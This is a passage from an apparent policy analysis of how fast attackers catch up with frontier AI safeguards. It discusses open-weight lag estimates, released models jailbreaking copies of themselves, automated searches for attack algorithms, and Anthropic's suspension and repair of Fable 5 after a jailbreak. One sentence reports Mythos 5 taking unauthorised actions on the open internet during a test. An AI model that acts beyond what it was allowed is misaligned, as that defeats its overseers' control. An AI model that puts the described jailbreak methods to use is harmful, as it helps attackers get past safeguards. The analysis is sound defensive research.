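The prices for short tasks cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they compare the cost of equal work. An attacker could make 71 attempts at a range with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4 Pro gets less far on the ranges, so the extra attempts partly make up for its lower ability. An attacker trying to get past a model's safeguards can also make up for a modest capability gap with more tries, which low prices make affordable.

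Later cost figures come from stronger models. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run in AISI's December tests. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the computing cost at about $1,000.

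Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, because copies stay in circulation unchanged. The tools available to attackers can therefore only improve. If outsiders find a way to misuse a closed model, its developer can repair it, restrict it or withdraw it.

A developer therefore has to reduce the danger before publishing the weights. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. A version that kept the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, and removing it lowered the score by about a tenth. The released version still scored more than twice as high as K3. Moonshot also measured DeepSeek's open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%, so attackers already had a better alternative.

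### No direct measure of attacking skill

Nobody regularly publishes comparisons of how well open-weight and closed models attack other models' safeguards. CAISI's prompt-injection tests used GLM-5.2 as the target, not the attacker. Every lag above is therefore a proxy for the lag in the ability to attack safeguards.

General indexes are probably the best proxy for an attacker that works by conversation, because Panfilov and colleagues found that general ability predicts success at jailbreaks. Cyber ranges partly resemble a long automated search for prompt injections, since both reward a model that keeps trying and learns from failure. But knowledge of network passwords and memory errors helps little in persuading a chatbot. No test in the table measures persuasion, which Panfilov and colleagues suspect is important.

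The true lag in attacking skill could be shorter or longer than the proxies suggest. An outsider can train an open-weight model specifically to attack, as OpenAI trained GPT-Red, and it might then attack better than closed models that are more capable overall. But the lag could also be longer, because the safeguards of a newly released model are an unfamiliar problem, more like a private benchmark than a public one, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

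Researchers could measure the lag directly by repeating the Panfilov study's design over time. They would test every new model on the same targets and harmful requests, with the same number of tries, and record when an open-weight attacker first matched each closed one. Closed models usually refuse to act as attackers, so the researchers would need special access from the developers.

### The timeline with measured lags

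The table uses the measured lags in the formula *h* + *l*, which gives the time from a product's release until open-weight attackers match the model its developer tested it with. It sets *h* either to zero, for a developer that tests with the release candidate, or to 3.5 months, the length of Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview.

| Estimate of the lag | *l* | Wait if *h* = 0 | Wait if *h* = 3.5 |
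|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day | 2 months | 2 months | 5.5 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, 2026 | 4 months | 4 months | 7.5 months |
| AISI's cyber tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months | 7.5 to 10.5 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | 6 to 7 months | 9.5 to 10.5 months |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 8 months | 11.5 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 8 to 10 months | 11.5 to 13.5 months |

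Most 2026 estimates put the lag at four to seven months. At that lag, attackers using open-weight models catch up with the developer's testing model four to seven months after release if that model was the release candidate, and 7.5 to 10.5 months after release if it was 3.5 months ahead of the release candidate. The lowest and highest estimates widen the overall range to between two and 13.5 months.

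Mythos Preview is one real case to compare with these figures. Anthropic first used it on 24 February 2026, and on 4 November Moonshot published the weights of a model comparable to Mythos 5. The interval is 253 days (8.3 months), which combines an internal lead of 105 days with a lag of 148 days. This calculation assumes Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are equally capable and relies on three cyber ranges, so the interval is less certain than the dates.

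If Anthropic had spent the first six weeks using Mythos Preview to attack and repair another product, and released that product on 7 April, the testing would have shortened the protection to 211 days, or just under seven months.

For ordinary releases, it is safer to assume a lag of four to seven months, because no public evidence shows that developers routinely test products with a model 3.5 months ahead.

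Attackers also catch up less smoothly than the formula assumes. Their best tool stays the same until somebody publishes a better one, and then it improves in a day. If a developer schedules its next round of testing by the average lag, attackers could catch up months earlier than expected.

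## Turning a released model against its own safeguards

The catch-up times above apply to attackers who rely on open-weight models. Once a developer sells access to a closed model, an outsider can also direct that model to attack another copy of itself. The capability gap is then zero from the first day, however far open-weight models trail. At a gap of zero, the median fit of Panfilov and colleagues gives an attack success rate of 31%.

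The developer keeps an advantage only if it tested the release candidate against a model that is better at attacking than the candidate itself, such as a next-generation internal model or a specially trained attacker like GPT-Red. Even then, outsiders may try attacks that the developer did not. For example, Wallace and colleagues rejected any GPT-Red jailbreak that did not resemble a plausible user conversation, a restriction outsiders have no reason to adopt.

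The 31% figure is based on the assumption that the attacking model is willing to attack, but someone who rents a closed model has to use it with its refusal training in place.

### Studies of released models as attackers

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson et al., 2025) showed that outsiders could get most released models of the time to attack other models. Its researchers, at the data company Scale AI, wrote a prompt that made one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet do this. The same prompt worked on ten of the twelve other models they tried, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

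They also had models attack themselves on 50 harmful requests, mostly about weapons, hacking and other crimes. Over twelve months, the success rate of these self-attacks rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both OpenAI's and Google's. On the Panfilov curve, when the attacker and target are equally capable, the success rate is the same however capable they are. The rise therefore suggests that the models' skill at attacking grew faster than their resistance to attack.

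In a larger test with 200 requests, the best attacker models succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 60.5% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When an attacker model's own ideas failed, it received up to eight strategies written by experienced human red-teamers, so these figures reflect human expertise as well as the models' ability. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study, so its percentages apply only to older models.

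*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four reasoning models as attackers against nine target models, using 70 harmful requests and conversations of up to ten turns. Its headline success rate of 97% counts the requests that produced a fully harmful answer in at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings, which 68 of the 70 did. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the four attackers combined succeeded on only two requests.

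General ability was not enough to make a good attacker. Qwen3 235B, the largest open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, got a fully harmful answer on only 13% of requests, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 235B often revealed its strategy to the target, or lost track of its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak.

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) compared attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by a copy of itself and by GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. The target answered 466 patient questions for which a careless answer could do harm. About a third of its answers were unsafe before any attack. The share rose to 49% after one follow-up message from the copy, but was 28% after one from GPT-4o-mini. The result supports the claim that stronger attackers do better, but the standard for "unsafe" was lenient, and medical advice is a milder test than weapons.

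Other evidence suggests that an attacker may not need the newest model. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to generate attacks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors. The attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on average, on one set of 50 requests and another of 80. GPT-4o is well behind all three targets in general ability, so the Panfilov curve would predict a much lower rate. A good method can apparently make up for more than a generation of progress.

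Coding agents can also attack indirectly, by writing the algorithms that search for attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 started from 33 published algorithms and spent 100 rounds of experiments improving on them. The target was an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful requests past the classifier, compared with 47.5% for the best existing one. On a separate test of prompt injection, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did as well as Opus 4.6, so an outsider would not have needed the closed model. These algorithms need access to the target's weights, so outsiders cannot use them directly on a closed model.

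| Attacker | Target | Requests | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 200 | 97.5% | Kritz and colleagues |
| o3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 60.5% | Kritz and colleagues |
| Any of four reasoning models | Claude 4 Sonnet | 70 | 2.9% | Hagendorff and colleagues |
| Any of four reasoning models | GPT-4o | 70 | 61.4% | Hagendorff and colleagues |
| Any of four reasoning models | DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 90% | Hagendorff and colleagues |
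| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A copy of itself | 466 | 49% | Sheoran and Hao |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 28% | Sheoran and Hao |
| GPT-4o | Three closed models of 2025 and 2026 | 130 | About 80% | *For Research Purpose Only* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing algorithms | OpenAI's open-weight classifier | 40 | 80% | *Claudini* |

None of these studies set one of the latest flagship models against itself, so they don't establish the current success rate at zero gap.

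### Whether a model's safeguards stop it from attacking

Developers' reply to the zero-gap argument is that training a model not to help with weapons should also stop it from writing jailbreaks. An outsider would then have to jailbreak the model before it would help write a jailbreak, and would gain nothing if both jailbreaks took the same effort. This reply holds only if the model refuses to write jailbreaks at least as firmly as it refuses the harmful request itself.

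In 2025, released models usually did not refuse to help attack safeguards. Kritz and colleagues wrote one prompt that they could reuse for ten other models and any number of harmful requests. Of the two models that did not become attackers, DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood the task and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused firmly. The researchers had developed their prompt on the October update of that same Claude model, so Anthropic's newer version had lost the firm refusal.

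Later evidence is more favourable to the reply. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) found that most safety-trained models refused to act as attackers, so it used open-weight Qwen3 models instead. In Sheoran and Hao's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write 8% of the first follow-up messages, 32% of the second and 54% of the third, although its instructions described the work as safety research. Their software sent these refusals to the target as if they were attacks, so only the result after the first follow-up is reliable.

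Refusals also became more common in a related task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested models on breaking into computers rather than getting past another model's safeguards. GPT-5 refused in 6% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 33% and GPT-5.4 in 56%, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused in only 10%. But 82 runs with GPT-5.4 still produced 36 without a refusal. When refusals vary from run to run, an attacker can start again, and a 56% refusal rate a little more than doubles the number of runs needed.

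Some refusals come too late to prevent a jailbreak. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue on ethical grounds, but only after identifying the jailbreak as successful. Kritz and colleagues saw similar behaviour in o3.

Training a model to refuse all such work would be hard, because red-teaming is a legitimate job and much of it looks like ordinary programming. All four coding agents in *Claudini* produced new attack algorithms. A model that refused would also be useless to independent safety researchers. Rahman and colleagues want developers to give vetted researchers controlled access to frontier models for this purpose.

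Even if a released model firmly refused to attack, outsiders could go back to open-weight models. In the earlier worked example, a copy of the target succeeded on 31% of requests, and an open-weight attacker five exam points behind succeeded on 20%. If the copy refused to attack on more than about 36% of the requests, however often the outsider asked, the open-weight attacker would succeed more often. Refusals can therefore restore, at most, the protection that the open-weight lag provides.

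### Classifiers, bans and costs

Safety classifiers can block an outsider when the attacking model receives its instructions, and again when the target model receives the attack or answers it. An outsider who uses an open-weight model as the attacker avoids the first check but not the second.

Simple defences around the target can help a lot. Sheoran and Hao had a classifier label each incoming message and add a warning to any that looked harmful. At the end of a four-message conversation, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's answers that were unsafe fell from 79% to 27%. The classifier often mislabelled the kind of harm by that point, but its warnings still helped. However, the classifier also flagged 45% of harmless questions, and one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 16%. A developer that wants to keep its customers would have to use a less sensitive classifier, which would let more attacks through.

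Giving the target model a fixed safety instruction protected it well against one attacker but less well against another. Hagendorff and colleagues added a safety reminder to every message the target received, and only five of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 then produced a fully harmful answer. Rahman and colleagues tested a single protective instruction against a stronger attack method, whose success rate fell from 90% to 61%. Neither study tested the classifiers that developers run on their own products.

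There is much less evidence on account bans. If the attacking model and the target model both run on one company's service, that company has records of both sides of the attack. If the attacking model is a rival's, each company has records of only one side. If the attacking model is open-weight, only the target's developer has any records, and they cover only the messages sent to the target. The outsider can then lose only the account used to send those messages.

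*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of jailbreak attempts against three Anthropic models. Two parts of the campaign were incomplete, which Franco attributes to a software bug and to running out of credit, not to a ban. But he reached the models through an intermediary's service, which may have made it harder for Anthropic to connect his activity to one customer. Someone who needs a particular dangerous answer might also attract more attention than a researcher whose requests cover every kind of harm.

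A single attack costs little. The attacks in *For Research Purpose Only* used roughly 10,000 tokens per request, which would cost 50 cents even at a hypothetical price of $50 per million tokens. Requests that the target keeps refusing cost more. In Kritz and colleagues' larger test, an attacker could try nine strategies, each with up to ten rounds of about six messages, for a maximum of about 540 messages per request. Franco abandoned one of his methods against Claude Fable 5.1 because of the cost, but he was testing 7,826 requests, and cost is a much weaker obstacle for somebody who wants one answer. Using an open-weight model as the attacker lowers the cost, but the outsider still pays for the target's replies.

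### Open-weight attackers that learn from a closed target

An outsider can run an open-weight model privately to generate attacks and send only those attacks to a closed model. The open-weight model can then use the closed model's answers to improve.

Franco's study shows how well this works against recent models, even with small attacker models. He used versions of Qwen with about 30 billion parameters, modified not to refuse. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The best method succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. The attacker used against Fable 5.1 was newer, which may explain part of the increase. The tests left out some of the protections around a commercial product, so real rates would probably be lower.

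Attacks succeeded less often against Fable 5 mostly because it returned no answer to 44% of the attempts in the two methods used on all three models. When it answered, the best method succeeded 9.7% of the time, about the same as the 10.1% against Opus 4.8.

Most successes came within the first one or two steps of an attack, so limiting conversation length would prevent few of them. Limiting failed attempts would prevent more, because across the two methods Franco needed about 12 attempts for each success against Fable 5.1 and about 37 against Fable 5. A developer that reviews accounts with many blocked or refused requests would therefore have many chances to notice an attack.

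Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can see how the target responds. In *IterInject* (2026), prompt injections against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, achieved one of nine goals when the attacker had a single try without feedback, and five of nine when it could revise its text after seeing the results. The study is tiny, but Kritz and colleagues found the same in jailbreaking, where none of their attackers produced a useful attack before seeing the target respond.

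An outsider with an open-weight attacker can also retrain it during the attack, which is possible with a rented closed model only if its developer allows it. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) updated the attacker's parameters after seeing the target's answers to each request. With 120 tries per request, this raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%. If extra tries follow Feng and colleagues' formula with *α* at 0.4, as assumed earlier, an attacker that was not retrained would need about 390 tries to reach 72.4%. Retraining can therefore offset a fairly strict limit on queries.

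*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes models with only a billion parameters that were trained as attackers and succeeded against much larger models.

An attacker model has a much harder time learning when the target refuses almost everything. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, trained a nine-billion-parameter attacker on requests about weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, chosen because thousands of earlier tries on them had all failed. When the attacker could learn only from the unmodified target's answers, it succeeded in one of twelve combinations of target and request. Nearly every try got the same refusal, so the attacker couldn't tell which tries had come closer.

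Because the targets were open-weight models, the researchers could then use the targets' weights to make the training easier. With this change, the attacker succeeded at least occasionally in all twelve combinations. Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so a closed model that refuses consistently gives them little to learn from.

That protection weakens if the target answers some forbidden requests more readily than others. Burzyński and colleagues trained the attacker on eight requests of varying difficulty, again using only the target's answers. On 39 new requests, the attacker succeeded 56% of the time against one target but only 7% of the time against the other. It probably learned from early successes on the easier requests.

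Training of this kind needs far more queries than Hu and colleagues' method. In the experiments on single requests, the attacker sent the target 64 tries at each training step. A developer that blocked an account after 120 harmful tries would interrupt the training before the end of the second step, so an outsider would need a great many accounts to finish.

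## Finding and repairing breaches after release

After release, a developer has to keep finding and repairing the weaknesses that its own testing missed. Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 has an unusually well-documented public timeline.

### The suspension of Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and reported on launch day that they had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of searching. A separate partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, both plainly and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Quartz (2026) reports that the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands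 of hours in total red-teaming the model.

AISI came closest to a breach, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing but not completing one. Anthropic released the model anyway. It thought preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

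These results use a strict definition of a breach. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, calls a jailbreak universal only if it lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, but an attacker may need much less.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. By 12 June the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government imposed export controls that day, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

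Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The new classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through and attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and a variation on it might get through more often.

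### The cost in wrongly blocked requests

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier used in the repair flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish a rate.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier model. At launch, its safeguards triggered, rightly or wrongly, in under 5% of sessions. People who work in computer security presumably had harmless requests blocked far more often than the average user.

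When a blocked request is switched to Opus 4.8, users can wrongly conclude that Fable 5 itself has become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a programmer's blog, reports that some users thought Fable 5 was less capable when it came back in July. An outside benchmarking firm found that Fable 5's weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

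Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them directly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and paddo notes that the affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model.

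### Two readings of how serious it was

The government treated the jailbreak as a matter of national security. Its order escalated the use of export controls, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Earlier controls had mostly covered chips and computing equipment, as *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* points out.

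This reading is defensible even if Amazon's researchers got nothing dangerous out of the model. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and safeguards were the main thing preventing Fable 5's users from getting access to similar ability. A successful jailbreak so soon after release was evidence that those safeguards might be weaker than they had appeared in testing. It would also have taken time to find out whether the same technique worked on more dangerous requests.

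Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. On this reading, the researchers had obtained routine defensive work that the classifiers were blocking only as a precaution.

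The comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report added little danger, although Anthropic ran it while its main product was off the market. It is weaker evidence about how far the technique could have gone. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's own tester, tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Still, the government lifted the controls only once the new classifier was ready.

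In another dispute from the same week, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 by prompting soon after launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### Repair time and the open-weight lag

The case is evidence against the premise that a developer can repair the important weaknesses before release. Anthropic's automated red-teamers and skilled outsiders had both looked for them, yet Amazon's researchers found one that they had all missed or left open. The failure was limited, though, because as of 30 June Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreaks, which had been the main target of thousands of hours of testing.

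The repair was quick compared with the lag. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, less than a third of the shortest open-weight lag measured in 2026 (64 days) and a small fraction of the usual four to seven months. The 18 days included time spent reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so training the classifier may have taken even less. If attackers can't find a weakness without an open-weight model as good as the target, a developer that can repair it within weeks has plenty of time.

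Amazon's researchers did not have to wait for such a model because they had Fable 5 itself and their own skill. The lag gives no protection against people in that position. The suspension limited the exposure to three days, during which anyone who knew the technique could use it on the public product. They would have had about three weeks if Fable 5 had stayed on sale until the new classifier was ready.

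Developers can't withdraw a flagship model every time someone finds a jailbreak. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it plans to start deploying partial defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

### Anthropic's severity scale

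The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, on which it had worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

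| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Scanners, public exploit tools or weaker models do as well | It gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks and targets does the technique work on? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
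| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers learn the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a finder who keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if no repair is possible in the near term, but cannot lower it.

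Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero ends the assessment and makes the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner detects it.

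By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The scale, which Anthropic helped design, would then give a zero to the jailbreak that took Anthropic's model off the market. The criterion is sensible, since an attacker gains nothing from a breach that yields what a free tool already provides. But researchers often demonstrate a new technique on an easy example, and reviewers who judge only that example may give it a zero without considering how broad the technique is. They would need to test the technique on harder tasks before scoring it.

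### What a jailbreak is worth

An attacker who wants a tool without monitoring can run the best open-weight model instead of jailbreaking a closed one. A jailbreak is therefore more valuable the further open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

In the terms of the catch-up formula, the released model stays at ability *A*, while the best open-weight model, *l* months behind and improving by *r* a month, stands at *A* + *r*(*t* − *l*) after *t* months. The most that a complete jailbreak can add to an attacker's ability is therefore

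gain = *A* − [*A* + *r*(*t* − *l*)] = *r*(*l* − *t*).

The gain starts at *rl* and shrinks every month until it reaches zero at *t* = *l*. If, for illustration, *r* is one point a month and *l* is five months, a jailbreak adds five points on release day, two points after three months and nothing after five. A narrow jailbreak adds less because it gives access to only part of what the model can do.

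An attacker gains little by breaking the newest model if open-weight models are close behind it. A wider gap makes breaking it more valuable, but it also leaves an attacker who relies on an open-weight model with a weaker tool for finding the jailbreak. We can combine the two effects using the curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted. For a target that scores 0.85 on their exam, the table shows the size of the gap, in their logit units, multiplied by the attacker's success rate.

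| Attacker's score | Gap to the target | Success rate | Gap × success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 31% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 20% | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 13% | 0.08 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 9% | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 1.33 | 4% | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 2.14 | 1% | 0.02 |

The product is highest at a score of about 0.75, so on these assumptions such an attacker has the most to gain from a moderate lag. The assumptions are crude. Usefulness to a criminal may not grow in proportion to a gap in exam scores, and an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts does better at long lags than the table suggests.

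The offset also disappears for anyone whose ability to attack doesn't depend on open-weight models, such as Amazon's researchers or an outsider who persuades the released model to attack a copy of itself. Their chance of success stays the same however far open-weight models trail, but the value of a successful attack grows with the lag. A long lag therefore makes good safeguards against them more important.

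The value of a breach can fall quickly. Once Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 148 days after Fable 5's release, an attacker who broke Fable 5's safeguards for help with hacking gained little over downloading Kimi. Many attackers would have stopped trying sooner, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own and that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attacks, which gives attackers another reason to prefer a downloaded model.

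A new release makes jailbreaks valuable again. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), five days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. But a jailbreak of the newest product may not reach the newest model. Paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the older fallback model to which the safeguards divert suspicious requests. Those attackers faced weaker resistance, but the model they broke was also less capable.

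Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to stop it from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so the classifiers should block less as other models improve. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Defenders can also make a jailbreak less useful by using early access to fix flaws before attackers can find them. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and a jailbroken model can't help attackers exploit those that have since been fixed everywhere.

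### Repair and attack in ordinary software

Software companies have long had to fix flaws in released products before attackers exploit them, and recently the time they have to do so has become much shorter. When the developers of an open-source program fix a flaw, the fix is often public before users receive it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Security researchers call the time between the fix becoming public and users receiving it the patch gap. Attackers used to need scarce expertise to take advantage of it.

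Ament and colleagues' Firefox experiment, reported in October 2026, tested whether an open-weight model could supply that expertise. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public at release. It produced a working exploit for all six, and no company's safeguards interfered. A user who merely visited a malicious page could have lost files or saved passwords. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest took 12.

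A real attacker's first exploit would cost more than $1,000. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, which included building a realistic test environment. They also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

Closed models had shown the same ability earlier in the year. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and another eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes and the slowest full exploit took about 5.7 hours. The Axios story appeared on 8 June, and Epoch AI published the Firefox report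 less than five months later, on 29 October. One browser release can contain many fixes, and an attacker needs only one that yields a working exploit, so GLM-5.3's six out of six does not make it a better attacker than Mythos Preview.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which is quick for software that hundreds of millions of people use, but too slow if attackers need only a day or two. Anthropic's 18 days look very slow by comparison.

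The comparison with browsers is unfair to model developers in one respect, because a closed model runs on its developer's servers. A new classifier therefore protects every user as soon as the developer switches it on. The developer doesn't have to publish the classifier, so attackers can't study the fix or exploit a patch gap. They also can't practise attacks on a private copy of the model, as they can with a browser.

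In other respects, model developers have a harder job than software developers. A programmer can usually fix a memory error completely without inconveniencing users. Anthropic's repair blocked one technique almost all of the time, but it made the model less useful for ordinary coding and may have left similar techniques working. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. A fast repair is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a browser.

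### Outside tests since June

Independent evidence on the newest safeguards is thin, and testers report their effort in different units.

| Target | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, before release | Paid outside testers | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, before release | AISI | A brief first round | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | Amazon | Not published | A narrow jailbreak |
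| Fable 5 | Franco | About 37 attempts per success | Individual harmful answers |
| Fable 5.1 | Franco | About 12 attempts per success | Individual harmful answers |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Often hours | Universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity |

The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 do not establish that Anthropic's safeguards are stronger. AISI had several rounds of testing and privileged access with GPT-5.6, while the published result for Fable 5 comes from a short first look. Franco's figures measure harmful answers to single questions, which are much smaller breaches than a jailbreak that opens up long hacking tasks.

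Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this does not rule out jailbreaks rated up to CJS-3 on the company's own scale. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 models seem to have had no public outside tests of their safeguards, so the 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's tests on its own collection of jailbreaks.

AISI has also lost some of its access. Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and data from its classifiers, and had changed its defences in response to their findings. The public explanations do not account for the reduced access. Weeks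 before declining the test, Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the open internet during an AISI test that ran without the usual safeguards.

AISI could still test the models later, but Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, would already be on sale when Anthropic had to repair whatever AISI found.

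## What lengthens or shortens the lead

The time a developer has before attackers catch up depends on the internal lead *h* and the open-weight lag *l*, both of which can change. Rivals can shorten the lag by copying what a closed model does, and theft of the model could end the whole lead in a day. Faster research changes the size of the capability gap that each month of lead represents. Companies and governments also change *h* directly when they hold a model back.

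### Distillation

A company that distils a rival's model can do more than train its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using Claude to generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning and to grade answers, so Claude in effect supplied the rewards. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer. A student model trained on such text learns the reasoning as well as the answer.

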